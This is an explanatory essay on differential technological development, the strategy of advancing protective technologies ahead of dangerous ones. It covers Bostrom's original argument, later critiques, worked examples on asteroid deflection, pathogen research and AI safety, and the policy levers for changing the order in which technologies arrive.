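# Differential technological development: how the order of technological advances affects risk and benefit

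## What differential technological development means

Differential technological development is a strategy for reducing the dangers of new technology by changing the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come early and dangerous ones late. A technology is protective if it lowers the risk from another one, whether as a defence, a built-in safety feature or a safer substitute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of dangers that could end humanity or permanently cripple its prospects. The paper's clearest example is molecular nanotechnology, a then hypothetical way of building machines to atomic precision.

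Bostrom expected mature nanotechnology to let people build bacteria-sized robots that copy themselves and feed on dirt or other organic matter. Anyone who released a destructive version could wipe out the biosphere. A worldwide "immune system" of protective nanomachines could conceivably defend against this, but he judged it considerably harder to develop than the weapon. By default, then, the world would probably go through a period when the weapon was possible but the defence was not ready. Policing the weapon during that period would be hard because making it requires no rare isotopes or large factories that inspectors could find. Bostrom wanted defences in place before many independent powers could attack, because a technology is very hard to contain once many powers have it.

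Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom considered what happens if the dangerous technology arrives before the defence. In his scenario, a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, a device that can make a large range of objects from a design, feedstock and energy. Plans for dangerous replicators may already be on the internet, a reliable shield is much harder to build, and rival laboratories are close behind because most of the underlying research is public. He argued that the only option left is to keep the assembler from spreading until countermeasures are ready, through temporary limits on its uses, thorough monitoring, pressure on states that refuse to join and, if persuasion fails, force. Most of this programme would be unnecessary if the shield had come first, so acting sooner has some appeal even for those who reject the use of force. But Bostrom thought that states with nanotechnology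 might fall into an arms race even if they had defences against a limited attack, and a better sequence would not obviously help with that.

### Why timing and not a ban

In Bostrom's definition, the strategy is to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and speed up that of "beneficial" ones, above all those that make other technologies less hazardous. For biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral and antibacterial drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. "Beneficial" is a loose word here, since a better painkiller is beneficial but does not affect the risk from any other technology. The reasoning about sequence applies only to technologies that reduce the hazards of others.

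He proposed influencing the timing of technologies because he thought banning them outright would usually fail. If a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, he wrote, preventing its development is probably impossible. He was assuming a world of many autonomous powers with fairly little surveillance, and a technology that does not depend on rare materials or large manufacturing plants. Under those conditions, someone will break a ban. That is tolerable for some technologies, such as chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because a rule that most people obey still prevents most of the damage. With a self-replicating robot, however, a single breach could be fatal to humanity. He thought we could still influence the rate at which technologies develop, and potentially their sequence, though how much depends on who "we" are.

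Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, finds this passage too dismissive of partial bans. House locks will not stop a determined burglar, but they are still worth having. His historical example is nuclear power, which opponents never stopped as a whole. Even without a direct legislative ban, they plausibly stopped or greatly delayed certain kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop. On this view, commercial potential depends partly on public sentiment. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, reviewed attempts to suppress technologies from margarine to biological weapons. He found that none of the bans was completely effective, but counted a fair number as successes of a sort.

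Nielsen seems right that prohibition is not a permanent answer to a technology for which one breach is fatal. This does little to weaken the strategy, because a leaky ban can still delay the technology by years, and delay is half of what Bostrom asked for.

### How the wording changed

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom returned to the idea to answer scientists who say that cutting research funds is futile because somebody else will do the work. *Differential technological development*, a compilation of writings on the subject, reprints the passage. Bostrom assumed, for the sake of argument, a "technological completion conjecture", on which humanity will eventually obtain every important capability that technology allows unless research effectively ceases. But he argued that it still matters when a technology appears, who develops it and in what context, and that funders can change all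 of these. His statement of the principle, which the outline *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* reproduces in part, replaced "implementation" with "development" and singled out technologies that raise existential risk. He kept that wording in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where, as Nielsen quotes it, the protective technologies also include those that guard against risks from nature. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord emphasized acceleration. He allowed that preventing a risky technology may be too difficult, but argued that speeding up protective ones relative to it may still help.

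Other writers extended the idea beyond technology. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon proposed "differential intellectual progress" to cover certain problems in decision theory and the theory of value that they wanted people to solve before anyone built AI. A post for the research organisation Convergence Analysis defines "differential progress" more broadly, as putting risk-reducing developments of any kind ahead of risk-increasing ones, so even the spread of democracy might qualify. As defined, each term includes the one before it. But according to *Differential progress*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Bostrom came to count institutional designs and even ideologies as "technology". In that sense, "differential technological development" covers nearly as much as "differential progress".

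Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) brought the idea to research policy readers in *Differential technology development*. Their opening example is clean energy, where governments and companies deliberately brought forward a substitute for a harmful technology. They also considered the name "responsible innovation sequencing". Their claims grew more modest from draft to draft. The abstract of the October 2022 working paper proposed a "principle" of responsible innovation, while the December 2023 revision offered "one lens" for generating options, which people would then have to weigh on wider grounds. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), published in *Science and Public Policy*, took a new name and narrowed the target to specific risks across a portfolio of technologies. It kept the earlier advice to delay some technologies and advance others.

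### Neighbouring ideas

According to the EA Forum entry, Bostrom first proposed the strategy as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole. To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose a destructive replicator will become possible in 20 years and a working shield in 30, leaving the world exposed for ten years. If all research went at half the pace, the dates would become 40 and 60, so the danger would start later but last twenty years. If everything were instead delayed by ten years, the exposure would still last ten. Bringing the shield forward to year 19 would prevent the exposure. A general slowdown might still be worthwhile for other reasons, for instance if governments used the time to prepare, but it would not by itself make the shield arrive first.

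Speeding up technology in general is also different from changing the order of advances. *Differential technological development* quotes Paul Christiano, who imagines replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. People living through that century would be better off, but in the long run the same things would happen a hundred years sooner. Christiano's argument assumes that progress eventually reaches limits, after which a head start makes little difference. Changing the order of advances could still matter, because it could determine whether anyone survives to reach those limits.

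Regulation of a finished technology governs how people use it. A speed limit restricts how people drive cars that already exist, whereas a funder who follows Bostrom would have paid for seat belts and airbags before fast cars became common. The two approaches can be combined. His temporary limits on assemblers are rules about use, meant to prevent harm until a shield is ready.

Writers most easily confuse differential technological development with choosing who gets a technology first, and Bostrom did not separate the two. He called developments that help attack and defence equally "neutral" for security, unless they are made by countries "we identify as responsible", in which case he counted them as an advantage. That exception is about the balance of power. A responsible country could be years ahead of its rivals in both weapons and shields without changing the interval between weapon and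 shield. Nielsen adds that even a neutral advance shifts power within a society towards the people who control technology. Assuming that the remedy for technology is more technology therefore already favours those people.

### Four premises

Put as an argument, the case for changing the order of two technologies needs four claims.

1. The order in which they arrive affects the risk.
2. Somebody is able to change that order.
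3. That somebody can tell in advance which technology protects and which endangers.
4. The reduction in risk is worth more than the delay and the effort cost.

All four can hold for one pair of technologies and fail for the next, so nobody can settle the matter for technology in general.

The order in which technologies are developed matters only when they interact. Shields interact with replicators, for example, but painkillers do not. Even when technologies interact, if attack keeps its advantage however mature the defence becomes, a better order only delays the danger.

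According to the futility objection, nobody can change the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom noticed, in a footnote that *Differential technological development* reprints, that scientists almost never raise this objection when a policymaker proposes to increase their funding, although researchers abroad would presumably do that work anyway. Self-interest may explain the double standard, but he also gave a more respectable explanation. Suppose a technology brings a small benefit to its inventors and their country but causes a larger total harm to everybody, including that country. If the harm will occur no matter who invents the technology, even a largely altruistic researcher may as well take the benefit. But each country that reasons this way helps to make the harm inevitable, so the objection describes a failure of coordination at least as much as a law of technological history.

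Protective technologies are harder to tell from dangerous ones in advance than the nanotechnology case suggests, and Nielsen gives several examples on which informed people disagree. Many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield would make nuclear war more likely, even though it looks purely defensive, because a country that no longer fears retaliation is freer to strike first. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack is meant to deter one, but it can devastate another country. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with advanced AI, or might give companies and governments power over individuals. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously, but Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. He is most troubled that people on opposite sides of these questions tend to call their own answer obvious. He doubts that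 the category is well enough defined to guide long-range funding, and wants independent people to re-evaluate each case regularly.

Sandberg concedes much of this. He recalls that Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers then used it in designing the stealth bomber. But he thinks foresight is feasible when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology. Long before anyone built a nuclear weapon, physicists could expect it to be more destructive than chemical explosives because of the energies involved. Similarly, research that makes a pathogen more transmissible carries an evident risk of accident and misuse. Foresight is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly, so that people can watch its effects and respond.

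These conditions are more useful for identifying dangerous technologies than protective ones. A missile shield seems protective because its defining feature is that it stops missiles, but the added risk comes from how rival governments respond. Similarly, Sandberg expects the strategy to work best when the protective technology acts directly on the problem, and less well for general-purpose technologies, which have many effects, some good and some bad.

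The strategy's downsides are the part that discussions of it most often leave implicit. Sandbrink and colleagues name two practical requirements, anticipating a technology's impact and intervening in its timing, and find both "sometimes viable". They leave the full weighing of downsides to a later stage of decision. The post for Convergence Analysis explains more directly why that stage matters. Delaying a very slightly risky technology that would greatly improve the lives of people now living reduces risk, so it counts as differential progress, but it may still be a bad thing to do. The post also tentatively suggests that advancing protective technologies is often better than obstructing dangerous ones. People generally like new technology and research funding, so obstruction meets more resistance, and it can also destroy benefits unrelated to the risk.

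### The same argument applied to AI

Muehlhauser and Salamon applied the strategy to AI by recommending that progress on safety outpace progress on capability. The Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, gives a reason in its reference entry *differential intellectual progress*. Building a powerful, safe system takes both kinds of progress, while building an unsafe one takes only progress in capability, so work that adds capability alone tends to raise the risk.

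A **model**, the core of a modern AI system, is a very large mathematical function, often with billions of adjustable numbers, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. **Training** sets these numbers automatically. A program scores the model's outputs or compares them with examples, slightly adjusts the numbers to make better outputs more likely, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers choose the data and the scoring, but they do not write the model's behaviour line by line and often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer.

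**Capabilities** are what a system can do, such as write software or design a protein, regardless of how people use it. **Safety research** aims to make systems of a given capability less likely to cause harm. Part of it is **interpretability**, which seeks methods to reveal what happens inside a model and why it produces its outputs. An interpretability researcher might look for internal activity that tends to accompany false statements. **Steering** means making a model's behaviour follow what its developers or users intend, for example by training it on people's judgements of its answers or by altering its internal activity while it runs. Steering does not require much interpretability, since developers can train a model to be polite while knowing very little about how the politeness works inside it.

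An **agent** is an AI system, usually a model with access to tools such as a web browser, that pursues a task over many steps. A chatbot might draft an email and leave a person to decide whether to send it, while an agent might read the inbox, write the reply, send it and book the flight it mentions. **Autonomy** is how long and how freely a system acts without a person deciding or checking each step. It depends on permission as well as skill, so the same model has little autonomy if someone must approve every message and a great deal if it may work unattended overnight.

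## How the timing of one technology changes the risk of another

The strategy assumes that the order in which two technologies arrive affects the risk. The effect depends on how the protective technology works. Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three kinds, which Sandberg defines in a chapter that draws on their work. A defensive technology reduces the danger from another technology without modifying it, a safety technology modifies the dangerous technology itself, and a substitute technology offers the same benefits at less risk.

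### Defences, safety features and substitutes

People are developing quantum-safe encryption before the threat it defends against exists. A fully developed quantum computer, which calculates using the quantum behaviour of particles, could break nearly all current encryption. The new encryption protects messages from such a computer without changing the computer itself. It has to be in use well before the computer exists, because a spy can copy encrypted messages now and decode them later. Suppose the computer is 15 years away and medical records must stay secret for 20 years. Any record a hospital has sent under the old encryption in the last five years is already at risk, so the hospital should have switched five years ago.

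Sandberg's examples of safety technologies include permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States began to adopt them in the 1960s. Engineers can include such a lock in every weapon if it exists before they settle the design, but if it arrives after 10,000 weapons are in the field, somebody has to refit each one and persuade the operators to accept the change. Sandberg cites the security engineering maxim that security should be "built in, not bolt-on", and adds that safety technologies often achieve little when they come late.

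A substitute helps by stopping people from adopting the dangerous technology. Suppose a country builds one coal-fired power plant a year, and each plant runs for 40 years. If a clean alternative becomes cheaper than coal five years sooner, the country builds five fewer coal plants and avoids 200 plant-years of pollution. Existing plants will keep running unless the alternative is cheap enough to justify closing them. Substitutes also have risks. *The low‐carbon risk society* describes twelve risk trade-offs each for solar energy, electric vehicles and energy-saving retrofits.

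The boundaries between these kinds are blurry. Sandberg counts seat belts and airbags as defensive because they leave the basic car unchanged, but one could equally call them safety features.

### The period of vulnerability

Bostrom called the interval between the arrival of destructive nanobots and of a shield against them a "period of vulnerability", and the idea applies to any dangerous capability. The period begins when somebody can first use the capability and ends when a countermeasure is in use. If the countermeasure is in use first, there is no such period.

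The danger also depends on how many groups can use the capability, since each of them might misuse it or have an accident. Suppose one group has it for the first four years, ten groups for the next four and a hundred for the four after that. If one group holding the capability for one year counts as one "group-year", the exposure adds up like this:

| Years since the capability first appeared | Groups that have it | Group-years added | Running total |
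|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 5–8 | 10 | 40 | 44 |
| 9–12 | 100 | 400 | 444 |

If the counter comes into use after twelve years instead of eight, the gap is 50% longer but the exposure is ten times as large. Slowing the spread of the capability can help about as much as speeding up the counter. If the counter still takes twelve years, but only one group has the capability for the first eight and ten groups have it for the last four, the total exposure is 48 group-years. The table treats all groups as equally dangerous. In practice, the first group is likely to be a well-funded laboratory or a state, while the hundredth could be a terrorist group, so the true exposure may rise even more steeply.

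In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears in the most advanced AI models and when it becomes widely available. People can prepare defences during this time, but it may be short. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In the institute's evaluations from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. Developers can lengthen the buffer by limiting access to a new model, though an article in Lawfare notes that this also delays the model's benefits.

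If faster research brings both the danger and its counter forward by five years, the gap between them stays the same, just as it does when both are delayed equally. With $t_d$ as the date of the danger and $t_c$ as the date of the counter, $(t_c - 5) - (t_d - 5) = t_c - t_d$. The world goes through the same 444 group-years, provided the capability spreads as fast as it would have later.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives a reason why faster science might still favour defenders. In its model, large organisations at the frontier of science produce protective capabilities, while the danger comes from small organisations that lag behind. If the lag is $T$ years and science grows at a rate $g$ per year, the frontier is $(1+g)^T$ times as advanced as what the small organisations have. Faster growth therefore widens the defenders' lead even if the lag in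 years stays the same. With a 20-year lag, the frontier is 1.49 times as advanced at 2% growth and 2.19 times as advanced at 4%.

The advantage shrinks if AI gives small organisations some of the capabilities they would otherwise lack. If it gives them half, the factor is only 1.20 at 2% growth and 1.37 at 4%. If it gives them all, the speed of science no longer matters. The model is also about the overall balance of capabilities. A government could have twice as many capabilities as its attackers and still lack the one vaccine it needs, so the result does not show that faster science closes the gap for any particular danger.

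Some dangers may never have an adequate defence, so the period of vulnerability to them may never end. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defences because they would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. If there were ten such weapons, and an independent 90% chance of developing a good enough defence against each, the chance of covering all ten would be about 35%. The paper accepts that faster work on defences could avoid some of the risks, so the order of development still matters, but this is weak support for relying on order alone.

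### Arrival and deployment

The period of vulnerability ends when the protective technology is in use, which may be long after its invention. A vaccine, for example, protects nobody until people receive it. Sandberg notes that adoption of locks on American nuclear weapons lagged for many years after they became mandatory because the military resented them, and that someone may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

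The same problem arises in software, where a patch (a correction to a flaw in a program) protects people only once they have tested and installed it. *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model* (2026), which is about how companies deal with such flaws, distinguishes the defence a company intends from the one its machines actually have. Suppose a company installs patches once a month, and each round reaches half of the machines that still need them. A finished patch waits an average of 15 days for the next round, and the average machine then waits another month. The average delay between finishing a patch and installing it is therefore 45 days, and writing patches faster does not shorten it.

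*Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management* (2026) points out that criminals can exploit a flaw as soon as a public catalogue lists it or somebody publishes a working attack. So the announcement that lets defenders prepare may also start the period of vulnerability.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the general problem for AI as $\tau_{\rm AI} < \tau_{\rm response}$, where the time between deployments of important new capabilities is shorter than the time people need to assess them and put adequate safeguards in place. The paper adds that this mismatch does not prove that existing safeguards are inadequate, because restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or developers may hold a system back until further controls are ready.

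A late defence can still be worth having. In their 2022 working paper, Sandbrink and colleagues found that the strategy may be useful even when a harmful technology has already spread widely. In the table above, a defence that comes into use after year 12 is too late to prevent 444 group-years of exposure, but it prevents another 100 each year after that.

### When protection depends on context

Whether a technology is protective depends on the context and the date, although the examples so far have treated it as a fixed property. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which is poisonous if it leaks. Nielsen cites the switch to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a case in which the market reduced a risk to consumers. CFCs were safer in the kitchen, but they destroyed ozone in the upper atmosphere, and after a few decades people needed to replace them too.

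The astronomer Carl Sagan warned about defences against asteroids with an old story, retold in an article in Skeptic, about Camarina, a Greek city in Sicily. Its people drained a marsh to improve public health, but the marsh had also been keeping their enemies out. Once it was gone, those enemies wiped out the city.

### Asteroid deflection

Sagan and Ostro (1994) argued in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* that anyone who can steer an asteroid away from Earth can also steer a harmless one towards it. They judged the second task to be harder, but not by orders of magnitude. They expected that once astronomers had mapped nearly all of the roughly 2,000 large asteroids that cross Earth's orbit, an attacker might need only a few years to find a suitable one and divert it.

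Sagan and Ostro put the odds of discovering a large asteroid on course for Earth during the 21st century at about 1 in 5,000, or roughly two in a million per year. If the annual chance of a catastrophe from misuse is higher than that, building deflection technology early makes people less safe. The break-even point is actually lower, because an early deflector is needed only against objects that arrive with too little warning to build one. Sagan and Ostro expected decades or more of warning for asteroids, so they supported a telescope survey costing about $300 million and wanted to postpone deflection until the survey found a threat. The survey could also be misused, since it would give an attacker a list of asteroids that might be redirected toward Earth.

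Delaying deflection technology is also risky. *The Deflector Selector* (2018) points out that a deflection technology will be useless if it takes longer to develop than the time between detection and impact. That time may be only a few months for comets from beyond the outermost planets. Sagan and Ostro acknowledged this, but thought that a defence against such comets was probably unaffordable and would create even less acceptable risks.

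Founders Pledge argues in *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* that Sagan overstated the danger of misuse. Making an asteroid miss Earth is easier than making it hit, defenders could push an incoming asteroid away again, and people who want to kill on that scale have cheaper weapons. These are good reasons to think a deliberate attack is unlikely in the near future. But defenders need a deflector ready to push an asteroid away, so once one country has the technology, others have a reason to want it too. A mission could also cause an impact by mistake, so Boley and Byers (2021), in *Precautionary Planetary Defence*, ask whether space agencies should limit missions to the asteroid Apophis before it passes close to Earth in 2029.

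For large asteroids, surveying before building a deflector still seems sensible. A survey is useful whether or not anyone needs a deflector, while an early deflector adds protection mainly when the warning is short. The case for waiting to build one would weaken if astronomers found that short warnings were common.

### Pathogen research

Research is "dual use" if people can use the same results to protect or to harm. In Bostrom's example, Australian researchers modified the mousepox virus while trying to develop a contraceptive for mice. The modified virus killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones, and the researchers soon published their work. Both vaccine developers and attackers could learn from it that a modified virus might defeat a vaccine.

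Defenders and attackers can read a published result on the same day, but they may need different amounts of time to use it. Vaccine makers need trials, factories and a campaign that reaches millions of people. An attacker has to produce and spread the pathogen, which is also difficult, but does not have to reach everyone or wait for approval. So even research that seems to help both sides equally can open a period of vulnerability. More people are also gaining the relevant tools. According to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*, gene sequencing, gene editing and DNA synthesis have spread from elite facilities to commercial platforms and academic laboratories.

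Funders can sometimes separate the parts of a field and advance the protective ones first. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Richard Moulange argues that methods for tracing an engineered pathogen to the laboratory that made it can deter attackers without giving them any advantage. Sandberg suggests boosting work on vaccines against a whole class of viruses when researchers are making that class more transmissible.

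Speeding up a whole field is harder to justify. *What rough beast* predicts that synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms for chosen purposes, will matter little for security in the near term and give attackers modest advantages in the medium term. In the long term, it predicts stronger defences along with some new offensive uses. A funder who sped up the whole field would bring forward the attackers' advantages as well as the defences.

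### Safety features and riskier use

People sometimes respond to a protection by taking more risk, which economists call offsetting behaviour or risk compensation. For example, the encyclopedia article *Risk homeostasis* reports that motorists drove closer to the vehicle in front when their own had anti-lock brakes.

Suppose a new safety feature cuts the chance of a crash by 30% for any given style of driving, but drivers become careless enough to raise it by 10%. The chance of a crash is then 0.7 × 1.1 = 0.77 of what it was, a 23% reduction. Drivers would have to become 43% more dangerous to cancel the benefit. The encyclopedia article describes the effect of this carelessness as usually small compared with the benefit, though occasionally larger. It is hard to measure because, as Hoy (2023) emphasises, people differ in how much they value a safety feature. Those who buy it may already have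 driven differently from those who don't.

In climate policy, people may take more risk because they expect a protective technology that they don't yet have. *Life in the hole* discusses "mitigation deterrence", the fear that work on removing greenhouse gases from the air will weaken efforts to emit less. Markusson observes in *Beyond doing both* that many climate scenarios with large-scale carbon removal in effect allow a slower move away from fossil fuels. If governments cut emissions more slowly because they expect carbon removal, and it arrives late or fails to work at scale, the extra emissions will already be in the atmosphere. To avoid this, governments would have to base their emission cuts on the removal that is already working.

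Hurrying a safety measure can also create a new hazard. In the early 1970s, an American regulator hastily required manufacturers to treat children's pyjamas with TRIS, a flame retardant that later turned out to cause cancer in animals. The Cato Institute's *Redistributing Risk* calls this the classic example of a safety measure that became a source of risk. The rule might have been better if it had come after more testing.

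### Protective technologies that need the dangerous one first

Sometimes people cannot develop a protective technology without first having the dangerous one. A vaccine developer may need a sample of a virus, or at least its genetic sequence, before designing a vaccine against it. Quantum-safe encryption is easier to develop in advance, because mathematicians can work out much of what a powerful quantum computer could do before anyone builds one.

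When a dangerous technology is a precursor to its counter, the counter cannot come first, but people can still prepare for it and limit the spread of the dangerous technology while they finish the counter. With the figures used earlier, four years of work on a counter result in 4 group-years of exposure if one group has the dangerous capability, and 400 if a hundred groups have it.

AI companies often argue that they must build better systems to learn how to align them, that is, how to make them reliably act as people intend. Nielsen accepts this for the companies' own systems, but he expects the work to be destabilising because it will also lead to much more capable systems that nobody has aligned. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that before such systems spread, governments could work with the leading developers and use their most advanced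 models to build defences. The paper warns that this may not be enough if a model lets individuals cause great harm, or if models that capable are inherently uncontrollable.

Bostrom made a bolder argument of this kind in 2002. He counted superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, among the technologies worth having early, even though it is dangerous itself. One reason was that it would speed up nanotechnology and so shorten the time between the first dangerous replicators and a working shield. Nielsen objects that superintelligence makes the situation worse if it helps attackers more than defenders. In the earlier invented example, replicators arrive after 20 years and a shield after 30. If superintelligence makes both arrive ten times as fast, they come after two and three years, and the gap shrinks from ten years to one. If it speeds up the replicators tenfold but the shield only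 twofold, perhaps because the shield has to be built and installed all over the world, they come after two and 15 years, and the gap grows to 13 years.

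## Whether anyone can change the order

Differential technological development can reduce risk only if someone can change the order in which technologies arrive and knows in advance which one to speed up. Many people doubt both. Those who doubt that anyone can change the order often hold some form of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course whatever funders, regulators and protesters do.

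### The case for futility

Determinists expect that somebody will build any technology that is feasible and profitable, and that if one developer holds back, a rival will step in. Sandberg describes several attempts at control that fit this pattern. In 1996 the US Congress barred federal money from research that destroys human embryos, which cut off most work on embryonic stem cells. Private funders carried on, some states paid for research to keep it from moving overseas, and the field continues in the US and elsewhere. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption, but people could easily carry the code across borders. Drug prohibition has drastically reduced scientific research on the banned drugs, while criminal chemists have kept inventing new ones.

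Somebody may go ahead with a harmful technology even without rivalry or greed. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that well-meaning people will carry out harmful projects too often if each can act alone. They call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done this and had not, but it took only one person who thought a few rabbits would do little harm.

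In their model, a project has a true value of −1, so nobody should do it. Each person estimates the value with a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Each then has a probability $p$ of about 16% of going ahead by mistake. Nobody is biased, but whether the project happens depends on the most optimistic person's estimate, so the risk rises with the number of people. With $N$ people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is $1-(1-p)^N$, which is about 50% for four people, 58% for five and 97% for twenty.

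Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position be more reluctant to act alone. In one version of the model, where projects are as likely to be good as bad, each of four people should go ahead only if their own estimate of the project's value is at least 1. This advice helps only if people recognise that they are in this position. An online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, disagrees and defends acting without wide consent.

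### Why the date can still change

Bostrom replies to determinism that people can still influence when a technology arrives, who builds it and in what circumstances. The unilateralist's curse is compatible with this reply. Suppose 20 laboratories could build something dangerous, and each has a 2% chance per year of wrongly deciding to do so. The annual chance that at least one goes ahead is 33%, so the average wait is three years. If scarce equipment limits the number of capable laboratories to five, the annual chance falls to just under 10% and the average wait rises to over ten years. Somebody still builds it eventually, but defenders have about seven more years on average to prepare.

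Such bottlenecks exist. Nielsen points to the Dutch company ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. The US has pressed ASML since 2018 to restrict sales to China. People in the industry told Nielsen that the company's lead is surprisingly hard to replicate, and he thinks doing so might take well over a decade.

Technologies can also go unbuilt long after they become feasible. Charles Babbage conceived a mechanical calculating machine in the 1820s, and the workshops of his day could probably have made the parts precisely enough, but nobody completed most of it until 1991. Sandberg argues that many technologies develop slowly and independently of each other, so their order is largely an accident. For example, he sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and if they had come first, they could have prevented massive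 epidemics in the Americas. But some orders are fixed because one technology depends on another, as telescopes depend on clear glass.

Circumstances, too, can change whether a scientist keeps a dangerous idea secret. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and at first he vowed to tell no one. After war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off the British project.

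### Profitability is not fixed

Determinists also assume that a technology is either profitable or not. Nielsen disputes this, citing nuclear power, where opposition made some designs too expensive to develop. He anticipates the reply that those designs never had large commercial potential. But if a technology stops counting as profitable whenever its opponents succeed, the claim that nobody can stop a profitable technology becomes true by definition.

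Sandberg's review of past bans suggests that they tend to succeed when the technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single body can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning, apparently with success, but hardly anyone wanted it. A 2006 US law restricted online gambling indirectly, by stopping American banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites. This prevented a market aimed at Americans from growing, although some people got round the law.

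Nielsen is therefore right that bans deserve more weight than Bostrom gave them in 2002, at least for technologies that depend on big facilities or a few suppliers. Bostrom's pessimism about bans better fits his example of self-replicating robots, which anyone could build without rare materials or a large plant.

### The available levers

The most direct way to speed up a technology is to pay for research. Sandberg thinks the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each accelerated their technology by at least a decade, but both took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Smaller grants can work where firms struggle to raise money. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) describes an evaluation of US Department of Energy grants to small firms. The grants increased innovation in clean energy but had no measurable effect on coal and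 gas technology, probably because firms in those fields could already raise money more easily.

Governments can also promise to buy a product before companies are ready to supply it. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Suitable vaccines were already close to market, so the promise was more an incentive to build factories than to invent new vaccines.

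Taxes and liability make a harmful technology less profitable. A carbon tax charges for pollution as it happens, and liability makes a company pay for damage afterwards. Liability is a weak deterrent against catastrophes because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

Scientists and governments can slow the spread of knowledge by restricting publication. According to Sandberg, US secrecy orders on patents reduced follow-on invention even after officials lifted them. But secrecy is vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse, since a single group that favors publishing can reveal what everyone else would keep secret. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than good.

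A moratorium is a temporary agreement not to do certain work, and one defector can undermine it. The forum post *Thinking Out Loud* quotes a warning by Sandbrink and colleagues that delay may be difficult unless a single developer or a small coordinated group leads the field.

For protective technologies, the curse becomes an advantage. If a project has a true value of +1 and four funders judge it with the same random errors as before, the chance that all four wrongly reject it is less than 0.1%. This is a good reason to prefer speeding up protective technologies to holding back dangerous ones, though it assumes that one funder can afford the whole project. The advantage also disappears when everyone has to take part. Bostrom and colleagues note that a single refusal can then block a good initiative, as when a treaty needs every signatory to ratify it.

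### Directed technical change

Economists use the term "directed technical change" for their study of how incentives move research between fields. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, modelled an economy that can run on clean or dirty inputs, such as renewable energy or fossil fuels. Scientists in the model work on whichever technology offers more profit. Improving the more advanced technology usually earns more because its market is larger, so research goes to that technology and its lead grows.

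With one parameter set to a convenient value and both kinds of research equally difficult, the profit from clean research relative to dirty research is

$$\frac{\Pi_c}{\Pi_d} = (1+q)(1+\tau)^{\varepsilon}\,\frac{A_c}{A_d}$$

Here $A_c$ and $A_d$ are how advanced the clean and dirty technologies are, $q$ is a subsidy for clean research, $\tau$ is a tax on the dirty input, and $\varepsilon$ measures how easily one input can replace the other. Scientists choose clean research when the ratio is above 1.

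Suppose clean technology is half as advanced as dirty technology, and research on it is half as profitable. Without a subsidy or tax, all researchers work on dirty technology. A subsidy that slightly more than doubles the profit from clean research moves them all to clean technology. If clean technology then improves by 3% a year while dirty technology stands still, it catches up in about 23 years, and the government can stop paying the subsidy.

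If the government waits ten years before acting, clean technology will have fallen to 37% of the level of dirty technology. The subsidy must then multiply profits by 2.7 instead of 2, and catching up takes 33 years. A ten-year delay therefore postpones the crossover by twenty years.

These numbers probably exaggerate both the effect of a subsidy and the harm from delay. The model has a fixed number of scientists, so everyone who joins the clean field leaves the dirty one, whereas a real subsidy may attract new people and leave the dirty field almost as large as before. Early leads may also compound less strongly than the model assumes. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) estimates how much past advances in a field help further advances in it, on a scale from 0 (no advantage) to 1 (the maximum). His estimate for automation technology is 0.23, which is enough to amplify the effect of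 a subsidy but not enough to lock research into one field forever.

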